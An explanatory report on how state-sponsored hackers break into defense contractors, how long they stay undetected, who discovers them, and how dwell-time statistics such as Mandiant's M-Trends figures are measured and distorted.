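# How Long State Intruders Stayed Undetected in Defense Contractors, and Who Found Them

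## How a state intrusion into a defense contractor unfolds and who can notice it

A defense contractor is a company that develops, makes or maintains something for a country's armed forces. Since at least the 2000s, foreign governments have broken into these companies' networks to copy designs, plans and correspondence. State intruders are the hacking groups that work for or with these governments; many sources call them "advanced persistent threats", or APTs. They have often stayed inside a contractor's network for months, sometimes years, before anyone on the defending side noticed. Dwell time is the time from the intruder's first access to that first detection. Often a government agency, a security firm or an investigator working on another break-in noticed the intruder before the company did.

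### What a contractor keeps on its network

The defense industry includes more than the well-known makers of aircraft and missiles. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in Kalka's *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, covers domestic and foreign organizations "at all levels" that research, design, produce or maintain military systems and their parts, along with suppliers of software and other critical services. A contractor may be a company with 100,000 employees or a machine shop that mills one bracket.

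Contractors do their classified work on separate systems that the government must approve. Everything else runs on an ordinary company network, with Windows computers, email, shared folders and, in many firms, the Microsoft 365 cloud service. Staff have to exchange drawings with suppliers and write to military customers, which would be slow and costly on classified systems, so a great deal of sensitive material is stored on the ordinary network.

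*Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the NSA, shows how valuable this material is to a spy. It covers Russian intrusions between January 2020 and February 2022 into firms cleared for secret work. The stolen material the agencies describe was unclassified and consisted of emails, company documents and export-controlled technology. In one 2021 case, the intruders copied hundreds of documents about a firm's products, its relations with other countries, and its personnel and legal affairs. The agencies note that many contract awards are public, but that everyday emails between employees and government customers often contain research details, program updates and funding status.

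The firm owns this network, and the government does not monitor it. Bailey Bickley, who heads the defense-industry work of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told ClearanceJobs that the NSA has unusual insight into foreign hackers' plans but "rightly" lacks visibility into how they target company networks at home. The firm can see its own machines but usually knows little about the intruder. This split between the agency's knowledge and the firm's access explains much of the record on dwell time.

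### The steps, and the trace each one leaves

Defenders usually describe an intrusion as a sequence. The best-known version comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by three employees of the contractor Lockheed Martin. Their "kill chain" has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target;
2. weaponization, in which the intruder packs malicious code into a harmless-looking file;
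3. delivery of that file;
4. exploitation, when the code runs;
5. installation of a lasting back door;
6. command and control, when the infected machine contacts a command-and-control server, a machine outside the network through which the intruder sends orders and receives data;
7. actions on objectives, usually theft.

The paper argued that an intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. By the same logic, a defender who detects something at stage six can assume that the first five have already succeeded. The seventh stage matters most for dwell time, and it helps to divide it into lateral movement (the spread from the first machine to others), collection, exfiltration (the transfer of data out of the network) and maintaining access. Real intrusions are also less orderly than the list. *APT Case RUAG* (GovCERT.ch, 2016) shows this with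 a simplified version of the model in which phases overlap and intruders repeat them.

An indicator of compromise is a trace that shows a known intruder's presence. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish three types. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as a server's internet address or the sender's address on an email. Computed indicators are calculated from data. The most common is a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Behavioral indicators combine these, for example a back door that contacts a certain address at a certain rate and is then replaced by a second program with a known fingerprint. Addresses and fingerprints are easy to share, since an agency can send a list to a thousand firms and each can search its own records for a match. But they quickly go out of date, because an intruder can rent a new server or alter a program. An intruder's habits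 are harder to change, but they are also harder to search for.

One victim of APT28, a group linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, in the summer of 2026 was a naval shipbuilder in a European NATO country. This comes from the security company Symantec, whose findings Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign*. Symantec named neither the firm nor the country.

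Intruders first choose a victim, and the contractor cannot see most of this work. They search conference proceedings and mailing lists for names, email addresses and hints about who works on what. Hutchins and colleagues list only one means of detection for this stage, the visitor statistics of the contractor's own website. State groups have since become even harder for contractors to see. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* describes Iranian spies who imitate recruitment portals, and hackers who write to employees at their personal email addresses, often outside the reach of company monitoring. An email provider, a job site or a security company that looks for imitation websites may see such an approach, but the contractor may hear of it only if the employee mentions it.

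An intruder's goal affects how long the intrusion lasts. Google analyst Luke McNamara told Help Net Security in *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that operations against government agencies often seek intelligence for immediate use, while those against contractors frequently seek intellectual property and research, or access for later use. A development program produces new documents for years, so an intruder who wants them has good reason to stay.

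Intruders leave their first trace on the contractor's own systems when they break in. In the Russian campaigns against US contractors, CISA and its partner agencies saw intruders guess passwords in bulk, send emails with shortened links that hid the true destination, and combine stolen passwords with known flaws in remote-access equipment. The mix of methods changes over time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned company's 2025 investigations, ranks software flaws first, at 32% of intrusions, and voice calls that trick employees second, at 11%. Email phishing accounted for only 6%. These shares cover criminals as well as spies.

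Bulk password guessing produces many failed logins across many accounts. The use of a stolen password that works is much harder to notice. The signs may be logins to several accounts from one internet address, or "impossible travel", where the same user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. The firm can find these signs in its login records, if it keeps them. A cloud provider can also see them, because logins to its service pass through its machines.

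At the shipbuilder, an employee opened a Word document from an email on July 24. InternetUA's *Російські хакери два місяці залишалися непоміченими в мережі оборонного підприємства НАТО* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same case, adds that the document assembled its malicious code only as it ran, which helped it get past scanners that inspect stored files. The code then restarted the web browser in a window outside the visible part of the screen. The kill-chain paper lists alert employees as one of the defenses, but an employee could see very little of this attack.

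Outsiders see least during lateral movement because the traffic stays inside the firm's network. In a Windows network, intruders usually target Active Directory, the central register of accounts and permissions. The Russian groups in the 2022 advisory mapped it, connected to the servers that hold it and copied its database, which gave them credentials for other accounts. The traces are records of commands, administrator accounts in use at odd times, and connections between machines that don't normally communicate. The firm's staff can find these traces, and so can a security company whose endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the machines, since many EDR products report back to their maker. APT28 reached this step at the shipbuilder within three days. By July 27, according to InternetUA, it had built a hidden tunnel into the internal network with OpenSSH, a remote-access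 tool that comes with Windows. It also ran a script to capture employees' login data.

Intruders used to carry out these steps by hand, but they are starting to use AI for some of them. DiMolfetta reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (November 2026) that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI platforms to impersonate recruiters, spread through networks and analyze what they have stolen. If software does the spreading, defenders may have hours to react instead of days.

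Collection means finding and gathering useful files. It can look much like office work, since the intruder opens documents and mailboxes with a valid account. In one case in CISA's advisory, the intruders logged in to a firm's Microsoft 365 as its most powerful administrator and changed the permissions of an application the firm already used, so that it could read every internal web page, user profile and mailbox. The firm can find that change in the service's audit log, but only if someone has switched the log on and reads it.

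*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spy groups that skip office computers altogether. They break into routers and remote-access devices at the edge of the network and read the data and passwords passing through. These devices have little storage and cannot run the usual security software, so investigators find little evidence.

Exfiltration sends data outside the firm's network, which gives several outsiders their first chance to notice the intrusion. The firm's own firewall may record a large transfer or regular contact with an unfamiliar address, and its internet provider carries the traffic. Whoever watches the receiving server has the best view, because several victims may be sending data to it. An intelligence agency or a security company can learn of a break-in this way without any access to the victim. To avoid this exposure, intruders relay the data through other machines.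 The Russian groups in the advisory sent encrypted traffic through rented servers and through routers in homes and small offices, whose addresses do not stand out in a contractor's logs. The hackers at the shipbuilder tested whether they could reach Dropbox, Google, Microsoft and Mega, possibly because an upload to a popular storage service attracts little attention. Symantec could not determine whether they took anything.

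Throughout the intrusion, intruders also work to keep their access. Some install several back doors. In some of the Russian cases, the agencies found no malware for maintaining access and concluded that the intruders probably relied on valid passwords. When victims reset the passwords of accounts they knew were compromised, the intruders moved to other accounts, and in multiple cases they kept access for at least six months. The signs a defender can still notice are a dormant account becoming active or an administrator account behaving strangely after a reset. How long a firm keeps its activity logs limits what anyone can reconstruct later. CISA asks for at least 180 days, so a firm that keeps logs for only that long may be unable to see how a year-old intrusion began.

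### Four routes to discovery

An intrusion can come to light in four ways:

- The firm's own government sees the intruder, for instance on a server that it watches, and warns the firm.
- A foreign intelligence service or cyber agency sees the intruder and passes a tip to its counterpart in the firm's country.
- Investigators at work on another victim's break-in find traces that lead to the firm.
- The firm's own staff or tools notice.

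The last of these is internal detection, and the others are external notification. In ordinary crime, victims can also learn of an intrusion from the intruders themselves, because extortionists announce themselves when they want money, but spies have no reason to do so.

An outsider's warning tends to come late in an intrusion. A firm can in principle catch an intruder at the first login, but an agency watching a command-and-control server learns of the victim only when an infected machine contacts that server, after the intruder is already inside.

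Evidence from one victim can still help the next detect an intrusion sooner. Hookedge, the back door APT28 used at the shipbuilder, first became public in August 2026, when Recorded Future (2026) described it based on earlier campaigns against government and diplomatic organizations in Romania, Spain and Türkiye. Any firm could then search its own machines for Hookedge, about a month after the shipbuilder was infected.

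### Who does what in the United States

The FBI investigates intrusions on US soil, both as crimes and as foreign espionage, and takes reports through its field offices and a 24-hour watch center. The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers abroad, but it helps companies at home rather than monitoring them. Any firm that has Defense Department contracts or access to the department's non-public information can use NSA services for free, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious addresses. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is a civilian agency that publishes warnings and gives technical help to victims in every sector.

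The Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) is the Pentagon's designated recipient of contractors' incident reports, which most defense contracts require within 72 hours of discovery. It also runs a voluntary exchange with more than 1,300 companies. Kalka, who directs the exchange, says that 131,000 indicators of compromise were shared in fiscal year 2025 and that 95% of its threat data is not commercially available. DC3 also analyzes logs from more than 350 contractors' firewalls. This is a partial exception to the rule that the government cannot see into these networks, though 350 is a small number for an industry this size.

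The military investigative services, including the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, handle crimes and espionage that affect their own branch. Navy investigators can therefore take on the theft of a Navy design even if it was stolen from a private company's server. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) does forensic work for these cases.

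### How long, and found by whom

The main questions about any intrusion in this field are how long the intruder was inside before anyone on the defending side noticed, and who noticed. Even a recent and fairly well documented case can leave both open. The last direct commands that Symantec saw at the shipbuilder date from July 31, one week after the infection, but parts of the malware were active in late August and again on September 24. InternetUA reports that the intrusion went unnoticed for at least two months. Antoniuk reports only that the operation spanned at least two months, and that the researchers could not establish that access was continuous. Neither figure is a dwell time, because the date on which somebody first noticed the intrusion is not public. It is also not public whether the shipbuilder's staff, Symantec or a government raised the alarm.

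## How dwell time is measured and what distorts the figures

Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time in its yearly *M-Trends* reports, which draw on the break-ins its consultants investigated the year before. In the 2026 edition, Kutscher puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, meaning that half of the intruders were noticed within two weeks. For espionage cases alone, the median was 122 days. That figure is the better starting point for studying state intruders, but it has problems too, beginning with how investigators decide when to start and stop counting the days.

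### When the clock starts and stops

Dwell time should be counted from the intruder's first access, but defenders usually don't notice it at the time. Investigators work backward from the discovery, through logs, files and login records, to the oldest trace of the intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* therefore counted from the "first evidence of compromise", which is all that any edition can measure. If the intruder got in earlier and no trace of that survives, the figure is too low.

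The end of the period is hard to fix because several events could mark it. Suppose an intruder enters a contractor's network on March 1. On June 10 a security program raises an alert, which nobody reads. On August 15 the FBI sees the company's files arriving at a server it is watching, and on September 1 an agent calls the company. Investigators confirm the break-in on September 20 and lock the intruder out on November 15. The public hears about it the following spring.

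The dwell time is 167 days, because someone on the defending side first noticed the intrusion on August 15. A company that counts to the day it got the call would record 184 days, and one that counts the unread alert as a detection would record 101. The intruder had access for 259 days, which is the most important figure for estimating how much was stolen.

Published figures use several of these end points, sometimes without specifying which. In Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2011, the heading of one chart describes the time from the earliest evidence of compromise to "Mandiant's involvement", but the chart's label describes the time before detection. Detection and Mandiant's involvement can be weeks apart if a company first tries to deal with the problem alone. The six months or more that CISA and its partner agencies reported for some Russian intrusions is the time the intruders had access,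 including time after the victims had started resetting passwords. In news coverage, the only firm date is often the date of disclosure, which depends on lawyers and regulators as much as on anyone's ability to detect an intruder.

### The 2025 figures by discovery route

In 52% of the 2025 investigations, the victim's own staff or tools found the first evidence of the intrusion. An outside body, such as a law enforcement agency or a security company, told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%, typically with a ransom note. The median dwell time was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion, 26 days when an outside body reported it, and 7 days when the attackers revealed it.

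Kutscher also gives a figure of 25 days for external notification in general, and calls it a significant increase from 11 days in 2024. This increase does not reliably show that agencies and security companies became slower, and they probably didn't, because *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave a median of 26 days for outside bodies in 2024, the same as in 2025. The 11 days for 2024 appear to include the cases in which attackers made contact, which had a median of 5 days. It is unclear why those cases lowered the combined figure by 15 days in 2024 but by only one day in 2025.

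An agency can only warn a company about an intrusion that the company hasn't already found. Internal staff catch some intrusions quickly, which leaves outsiders with the ones that ran longer. The gap between 9 and 26 days therefore doesn't prove that outsiders are slower than internal staff.

A median also doesn't show the long cases, which are the ones that matter for espionage. In 2025, 41.5% of intrusions went undetected for a week or less, but 11.6% lasted more than six months and 6% more than a year. Mandiant explained in 2018 that it prefers the median because a few extreme cases can't move it much. Even if every case lasted only the minimum for its band in Kutscher's table (8 days for the band from 8 to 30 days, for example), the mean would be about 45 days, more than three times the median.

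North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and send their pay home, had a median dwell time of 122 days, the same as espionage intrusions, but their figure is really a length of employment. When the overall median rose from 11 to 14 days, Kutscher attributed the rise in the announcement to intruders' growing skill at evading defenses, while the full report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. A larger share of espionage cases would raise the median even if each spy stayed undetected only as long as before. Mandiant reports that spy groups doubled from 8% to 16% of all the hacking groups in its investigations, so the change in the mix probably accounts for at least part of the rise.

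### From 416 days to 14

The series goes back to 2011. The table uses figures from the 2026 edition and shows the median dwell time in days for each year of investigations. Cases where the attackers announced themselves count as "told by others".

| Year | All cases | Found internally | Told by others | Share found internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
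| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

In 2011, outsiders told 94% of victims about the break-in, and median dwell time was well over a year. The median then fell almost every year until 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) called the rise from 10 to 11 days in 2024 the first since the series began, though the table shows an earlier rise, from 99 to 101 days in 2017.

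The decline partly reflects companies getting better at watching their own networks, since the median for intrusions they detected themselves fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. But between 2017 and 2022, the overall median fell from 101 days to 16 even as the share of intrusions that companies found themselves fell from 62% to 37%. Most of the improvement in those years came from intrusions that others reported, where the median dropped from 186 days to 19. A ransom note counts as external notification, so a growing number of ransom notes would make external notification both more common and much faster.

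The victims changed too. In 2011 Mandiant worked mainly on crime and economic espionage, and aerospace and defense was one of the three industries that advanced attackers targeted most, making up at least 14% of their victims. In 2025 the four largest sectors in Mandiant's caseload were high tech, finance, business services and health care, and aerospace and defense accounted for at most 7.3%. The fall from 416 days to 14 therefore compares two rather different groups of companies facing different intruders, and I would be wary of citing it as evidence that defense contractors now find spies thirty times faster.

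### What ransomware does to the median

Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. They want the victim to know about the attack, so the dwell time is at most as long as they need to prepare. In 2025 the criminals announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, after a median of 5 days. The median was 9 days for all ransomware cases and 14 days for cases of every kind. Adding ransomware cases to the sample therefore lowers the overall median, even if no one gets better at detecting spies.

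In 2025, however, ransomware lowered the median only slightly, because it made up only 13% of the investigations. Without it, the share of intrusions discovered within a week falls from 41.5% to 40.5%, and the median stays between 8 and 30 days. If cases are spread evenly across that range, removing ransomware raises the median by about two days. Most of the gap between 14 and 122 days must come from the many other cases that are neither ransomware nor espionage, such as data theft for extortion, payment fraud and break-ins that defenders caught before the intruder's purpose became clear. Ransomware may have had a larger effect between 2019 and 2021, when the median for cases reported by others fell from 141 days to 28.

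### The APT1 durations

*APT1* (2013) contains Mandiant's most detailed early figures on a single state group. The company traced a long espionage campaign to Shanghai and concluded that Unit 61398 of the Chinese military was behind it. Mandiant had seen the group break into 141 organizations in 20 industries since 2006, with aerospace near the top of the list. The intruders kept their access for 356 days on average, and for at least 1,764 days (four years and ten months) in the longest case, returning periodically to steal more.

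The APT1 figure of 356 days and the *M-Trends* medians, which people often compare, measure different things. The APT1 figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise. It also counts time until the intruders' last known activity, so it may include weeks or months after the victim had found out. Both differences push it above a median dwell time for the same victims.

Other features lower the average. It covers only 91 of the 141 victims. In the other 50, the intruders were still active or Mandiant couldn't tell when they had last been there. Long intrusions are more likely than short ones to be in progress when someone compiles the list, so leaving out ongoing cases lowers the average. Mandiant also warned that many of its start dates were too late, because electronic evidence doesn't survive for long. The net effect is unknown, but "about a year" is a fair description of what Mandiant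 could see, and 1,764 days is a reliable minimum for the longest case.

### Short logs and late start dates

According to Kutscher, many organizations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and some keep them for 360. Detailed activity records from endpoint security software typically last 7 to 30 days, although alerts often remain for 180 days or more. If an intruder has been inside for 400 days and the only evidence is in a 90-day log, the recorded dwell time is 90 days.

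Besides logs, investigators can use the creation date of a malicious file on a disk, or an old backup that may contain a copy of it, to date an intrusion. Intrusions with a back door called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days, a figure that investigators could hardly have reached from 90-day logs alone. But intruders tamper with this evidence too. Kutscher describes a suspected state group that removed login records, deleted its programs from the disk while they kept running in memory, and altered the dates on files. Altered dates can even make an intrusion look older than it is. In 2011 Mandiant found back doors on web servers with dates that the intruders had changed to match those of legitimate pages nearby.

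Missing logs usually make dwell times look shorter, but the effect depends on the statistic. If a 400-day intrusion is recorded as 90 days, the overall median of 14 days doesn't change, because 90 is still above it. But 90 is below the espionage median of 122 days, so enough such errors would lower that median. The error lowers the mean in both groups. For a single company, losing evidence of how the intrusion began is more serious than recording the wrong dwell time. Investigators at the Swiss defense firm RUAG could not see how the intrusion had begun because logs from the early period were missing.

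### Whose cases enter the count

Mandiant's statistics cover only its own clients, which are companies that learned of a possible break-in, decided they needed help and could pay for it. The statistics exclude contractors that dealt with an intruder using their own staff or with help from the FBI or military investigators.

Drawing the sample from companies that called for outside help can distort the figures in both directions. Large companies with good security teams remove many intruders within hours and have no reason to call anyone, so the sample lacks some very short cases. It also lacks some very long ones, because small suppliers with no security staff may never notice an intruder. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

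A security company's median dwell time can depend heavily on which clients it counts. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compared Mandiant's median of about 11 days for 2024 with 7 days from Unit 42, the investigation arm of Palo Alto Networks. Sophos, a British security company, reported a median of 2 days across all its cases, but that figure combines two kinds of customers. The median was 7 days for customers who called Sophos in after a break-in. For those who pay it to watch their networks continuously, it was 3 days in ransomware cases and 1 day in the rest.

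Small samples make median dwell times noisy. Mandiant's median for the Asia-Pacific region rose from 6 days in 2024 to 15 in 2025, while its median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 27 to 20. The percentages in Kutscher's Asia-Pacific table are consistent with a sample of about 50 cases, so a handful of long espionage cases can shift the median. A figure for defense contractors alone would have the same problem.

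### The intrusions nobody has found yet

Dwell time can be calculated only after someone detects the intruder, so the statistics leave out undetected intrusions, whether they are still in progress or have ended. Statisticians call this truncation, and it can make detection look far quicker than it is.

Suppose 1,000 intrusions begin on the same day, and defenders have the same small chance of finding each one on every day that follows. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution. If the true mean is 3 years, the share found after *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/3), or about 49% after two years.

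Now someone calculates the average dwell time of those 487 cases. None of them can exceed two years, because that is when the observation stopped. The mean of the cases found within *c* years is

3 − c × e^(−c/3) / (1 − e^(−c/3)),

and for *c* = 2 this gives 3 − 2 × 0.513 / 0.487, or about 0.89 years. An analyst who knew only the discovered cases would report that intruders last less than eleven months, when the truth is three years. Nobody has made an error in any single case. After five years defenders would have found 81% of the intrusions, with a mean of 1.84 years, and after ten years 96%, with a mean of 2.63.

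The correction is simple if the analyst knows how many intrusions remain undiscovered. The 487 discovered cases lasted about 433 years in total, and the other 513 have lasted two years each so far, or 1,026 years. Dividing the sum, about 1,460 years, by the 487 discoveries gives the true mean of 3 years. Mandiant could have attempted a similar correction for the APT1 victims where it knew the intruders were still active. There is no count of intrusions that nobody has noticed, although the overlap between different agencies' lists of victims can sometimes give a rough estimate.

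Unlike this example, the *M-Trends* reports gather the cases investigated in one year, whenever the intrusions began. A yearly sample would give the right average if the number of new intrusions stayed constant and defenders eventually found them all. But if new intrusions increase by 20% a year, recent ones outnumber older ones, and the recent ones that defenders have already found are necessarily short. With the same true mean of 3 years, the cases found in any one year would then average only about 1.9 years. If intrusions were becoming rarer, the average would be too high. Mandiant saw APT1 break into more organizations each year, but noted that its own growing view of the group might explain the increase.

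If an intruder copies what they came for, deletes the traces and leaves before anyone notices, the case won't enter the dwell-time statistics, no matter how much time passes.

### Why a sweep finds the long ones

Some discoveries come from searching many networks at once. For example, an agency may obtain a new indicator of compromise and ask a thousand contractors to check for it that week. Such a search is more likely to find a long intrusion than a short one, because a two-year intrusion is present on about a hundred times as many days as a one-week intrusion.

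Suppose 100 intrusions begin each year, and ordinary monitoring catches 90 of them after a week while the other 10 last two years. The median dwell time is 7 days and the mean is 79. On any given day, about 2 short intrusions and 20 long ones are in progress, so a sweep that day would find about 22 intrusions that had been running for an average of 336 days. Someone who saw only the sweep's results would think that intruders typically stay for most of a year, although 90% of intrusions last a week.

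The size of the error depends on how much the durations vary. In the exponential example, the intrusions in progress on a given day would last six years on average if nobody searched for them, twice the true mean. The sweep interrupts them halfway through on average, so the recorded dwell time averages three years, the same as the true mean. Real durations usually vary more, with many intrusions lasting days and a few lasting years, and this makes the recorded average too high.

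Mandiant described a sweep of this kind in its report on 2011. One company with an experienced security team made it a rule to search every business it acquired for indicators of compromise before connecting the two networks. One search found an intruder, which the company removed before connecting the networks. Most acquirers that year learned of such intrusions only after connecting. Mandiant worked on a record number of break-ins that came to light during mergers, and first searches like these, which turned up intrusions that had accumulated over years, may partly explain the 416-day median for 2011.

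## Why the firm's own monitoring misses intruders

A contractor's monitoring of its own network can miss intruders at every stage. It relies mainly on records of logins, programs and internet traffic. A central system searches these records for suspicious patterns and raises alerts, and analysts decide which to follow up.

### A year inside one contractor

*Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (AA22-277A), a 2022 joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and the NSA, describes in detail one such failure at an unnamed US defense contractor. CISA worked on the contractor's network from November 2021 to January 2022, alongside a private security company the contractor had hired. The investigators found traces of the intrusion going back to mid-January 2021 but could not determine how the first intruders got in.

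| Date | What the intruders did | Where a trace could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2021 | Entered the email server, searched mailboxes within four hours and used an administrator's account | Email server's access records |
| Early February | Came back with the same account, then spent three days exploring the network and gathering contract files from shared drives | Access records, command records on the servers |
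| March | Used four software flaws to put 17 web shells (small programs that accept commands through a web page) on the email server, then put a back door on three machines | Files on disk, EDR |
| April | Used a remote-command toolkit to get further into the network | EDR, connections between machines |
| Late July to mid-October | Sent the remaining sensitive files to a Microsoft OneDrive folder | Firewall records |
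| Until mid-January 2022 | Kept their access, probably with valid passwords | Login records |

At least nine and a half months passed between the intruders' first known access and the start of CISA's response. By then the intruders had sent out the last of the sensitive files, and some of them still had access during the response.

CISA did not disclose how the intrusion was discovered. The contractor's staff may have noticed something and asked for help, an agency may have warned them, or the private company may have found the first trace. The intrusion was probably detected no later than the start of the response, but it may have been detected earlier, since firms sometimes try to handle a problem alone first. If nobody noticed anything before November, the dwell time was about ten months, more than twice the 122-day median for espionage cases.

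### Stolen passwords that work

When an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the login record looks much like the account owner's. At the contractor, the intruders used an administrator's account, a former employee's account, and a service account (one that belongs to a machine or program) for the office's multifunction devices, typically combined printers and scanners. They gave the service account a role that let it open other people's mailboxes.

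In this case, the email server recorded the logins, and CISA later found the former employee's account in those records. But apparently nobody at the firm had set up a rule to flag email access from former employees' accounts, or had the time to check for it.

A second login step, such as a code on a phone, stops intruders from using many stolen passwords. In their advisory on the Russian campaigns (AA22-047A), CISA and its partners recommended it for every user at a defense contractor. They advised against it for service accounts, which have no person to enter a code, and suggested automatic password changes instead, so a stolen service password works until the next change.

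The remaining clue is where a login comes from. CISA recommends searching for "impossible travel", meaning logins by the same user from places too far apart to travel between in the time, but warns that employees using a VPN can trigger false alarms because they appear to be somewhere else. Suppose a firm has 5,000 employees who each log in four times a day, and the check wrongly flags one login in a thousand. That makes 20 false alarms a day, or 6,000 in 300 days. If an intruder triggers the check ten times in that period, about one alarm in 600 is real. At 15 minutes per alarm, investigating them all would take about 1,500 hours, most of an analyst's working year.

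Intruders can also avoid the distance alarm if they can pick a connection in the employee's own region. The Hacker News (2026), summarizing Google's February 2026 analysis of the defense industry, describes Chinese groups that, like the Russian ones, hide behind ordinary home or business connections when they probe defense firms.

Some of the stolen passwords belong to other companies. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions into aerospace and defense firms by UNC1549, a group with suspected links to Iran. Because large contractors often have strong defenses, the group stole accounts from their suppliers and partners and logged in through the remote desktops that the contractors provide to those companies. The contractor's records showed a supplier using its usual service, and the password had been stolen on a network that the contractor could not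 see.

An intruder who sets up email forwarding may not need to keep logging in. One Chinese-linked group spent more than a year in academic, medical and military research institutions before anyone detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). The group stole logins for REDCap, a web application for surveys and databases. It then set up automatic forwarding to a Gmail account for every email containing any of nearly 150 search terms. This forwarding creates no activity on an employee's laptop for EDR software to record. Google identified and notified the victims.

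Stolen passwords also make it hard to tell when an intrusion is over. Some of the Russian groups stayed for at least six months. Because the groups could switch accounts after a reset, CISA and its partners told contractors with evidence of a break-in to assume that the intruders had access to every account. The full reset they recommend covers all user, administrator and service accounts, and includes resetting one central account twice, ten hours apart. A firm that isn't sure it has an intruder will hesitate to do this.

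### Tools that administrators also use

Traditional antivirus software scans for files that match known malware. EDR software also monitors behavior, such as a word processor that starts running system commands. Both have difficulty detecting an intruder who uses the same tools as the firm's IT department.

Impacket, the toolkit used in the 2021 case, is freely available. It sends commands to other machines through the protocols that Windows networks need for remote management, so a firm can't simply block that traffic. The intruders compressed the files with WinRAR, a common archiving program, which they had renamed to look like a VMware product. They then sent files to OneDrive at scheduled times so that the transfers blended in with normal traffic. EDR and firewalls can record all of this, but a firm whose administrators run similar commands every day has good reason to make its alerts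 less sensitive.

UNC1549 explored its victims' networks with a Microsoft-signed program and took control of computers through the firms' own remote-support software. That software normally asks the user for permission and displays a notice, but the group switched both off. The group also ran many of its commands through encrypted tunnels, and El-Banna and colleagues found that security software then recorded only a network connection, not what the intruder did.

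Even the group's custom programs were hard to search for. Every program it used after the initial break-in had a different fingerprint, including copies of the same back door within one victim's network, so an analyst who found one copy could not use its fingerprint to find the others.

Firms can reduce this problem without new technology. CISA advises them to limit the number of remote administration tools they allow, so that any other tool stands out. They can also stop using old versions of PowerShell, the Windows command system, which record little or nothing useful to an investigator, according to CISA's advisory on the Russian campaigns. Both measures help only if someone later looks at the records.

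### Machines without detection software

Firewalls, VPN gateways and hypervisors usually run a manufacturer's own system, on which the customer can't install EDR software. A VPN gateway is the device through which employees connect from outside. A hypervisor is software that runs many virtual machines, which work like separate computers, on one physical server. Firms therefore usually can't use EDR, the sensor they rely on most, to detect an intruder on these systems.

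BRICKSTORM is a back door for such devices. The 393-day average for its intrusions comes from *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which attributes them to UNC5221 and related groups with suspected links to China. Most of the victims were law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and other technology firms, so the figure is not an average for defense contractors. But SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* lists UNC5221 among the Chinese groups that use edge devices to stay for long periods in aerospace and defense firms.

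Companies often lack a complete list of these devices. Security teams don't monitor them, and the devices' logs don't reach the central system. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the logs from the time of the break-in had also expired before anyone looked.

An intruder who controls the hypervisor can get around the security software on the virtual machines it runs. In at least two cases, the BRICKSTORM intruders copied entire virtual servers that held passwords. The originals probably had security software, but the intruders never switched the copies on, so the software in them never started. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder copied the server that holds a network's accounts and deleted the copy, all within 28 minutes. VMware's management software recorded each step, but in a log that many security teams don't collect.

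Intruders can also interfere with such logs. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited VMware ESX Zero-Day to Reduce Audit Trail Visibility* (2026) describes attacks on the US legal sector in which the group Warp Panda exploited a logging flaw in VMware's hypervisor. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix, and usually before defenders know what to look for. According to Google, Chinese groups used more zero-days in 2025 than any other country's state groups, and some of them, including UNC5221, concentrate on security appliances and edge devices.

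UNC5221 was still active in October 2026, when Kapko (2026) reported in *Prolific Chinese espionage group exploits BeyondTrust zero-day* that the group was exploiting a flaw in products from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access software. The first known attack had taken place almost seven weeks earlier.

### Long quiet phases

Monitoring works best on activity that is frequent or large. An intruder who does nothing for weeks gives a firm very little to detect while older records expire.

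CISA's timeline for the 2021 case lists no specific activity between April and late July. The intruders may have paused, or been active without leaving a lasting trace. By late July, a firm with ordinary settings would no longer have had the detailed EDR records from April, so it could not have connected the large transfers to the earlier commands. The intruders at the Swiss firm RUAG also alternated between active and quiet phases.

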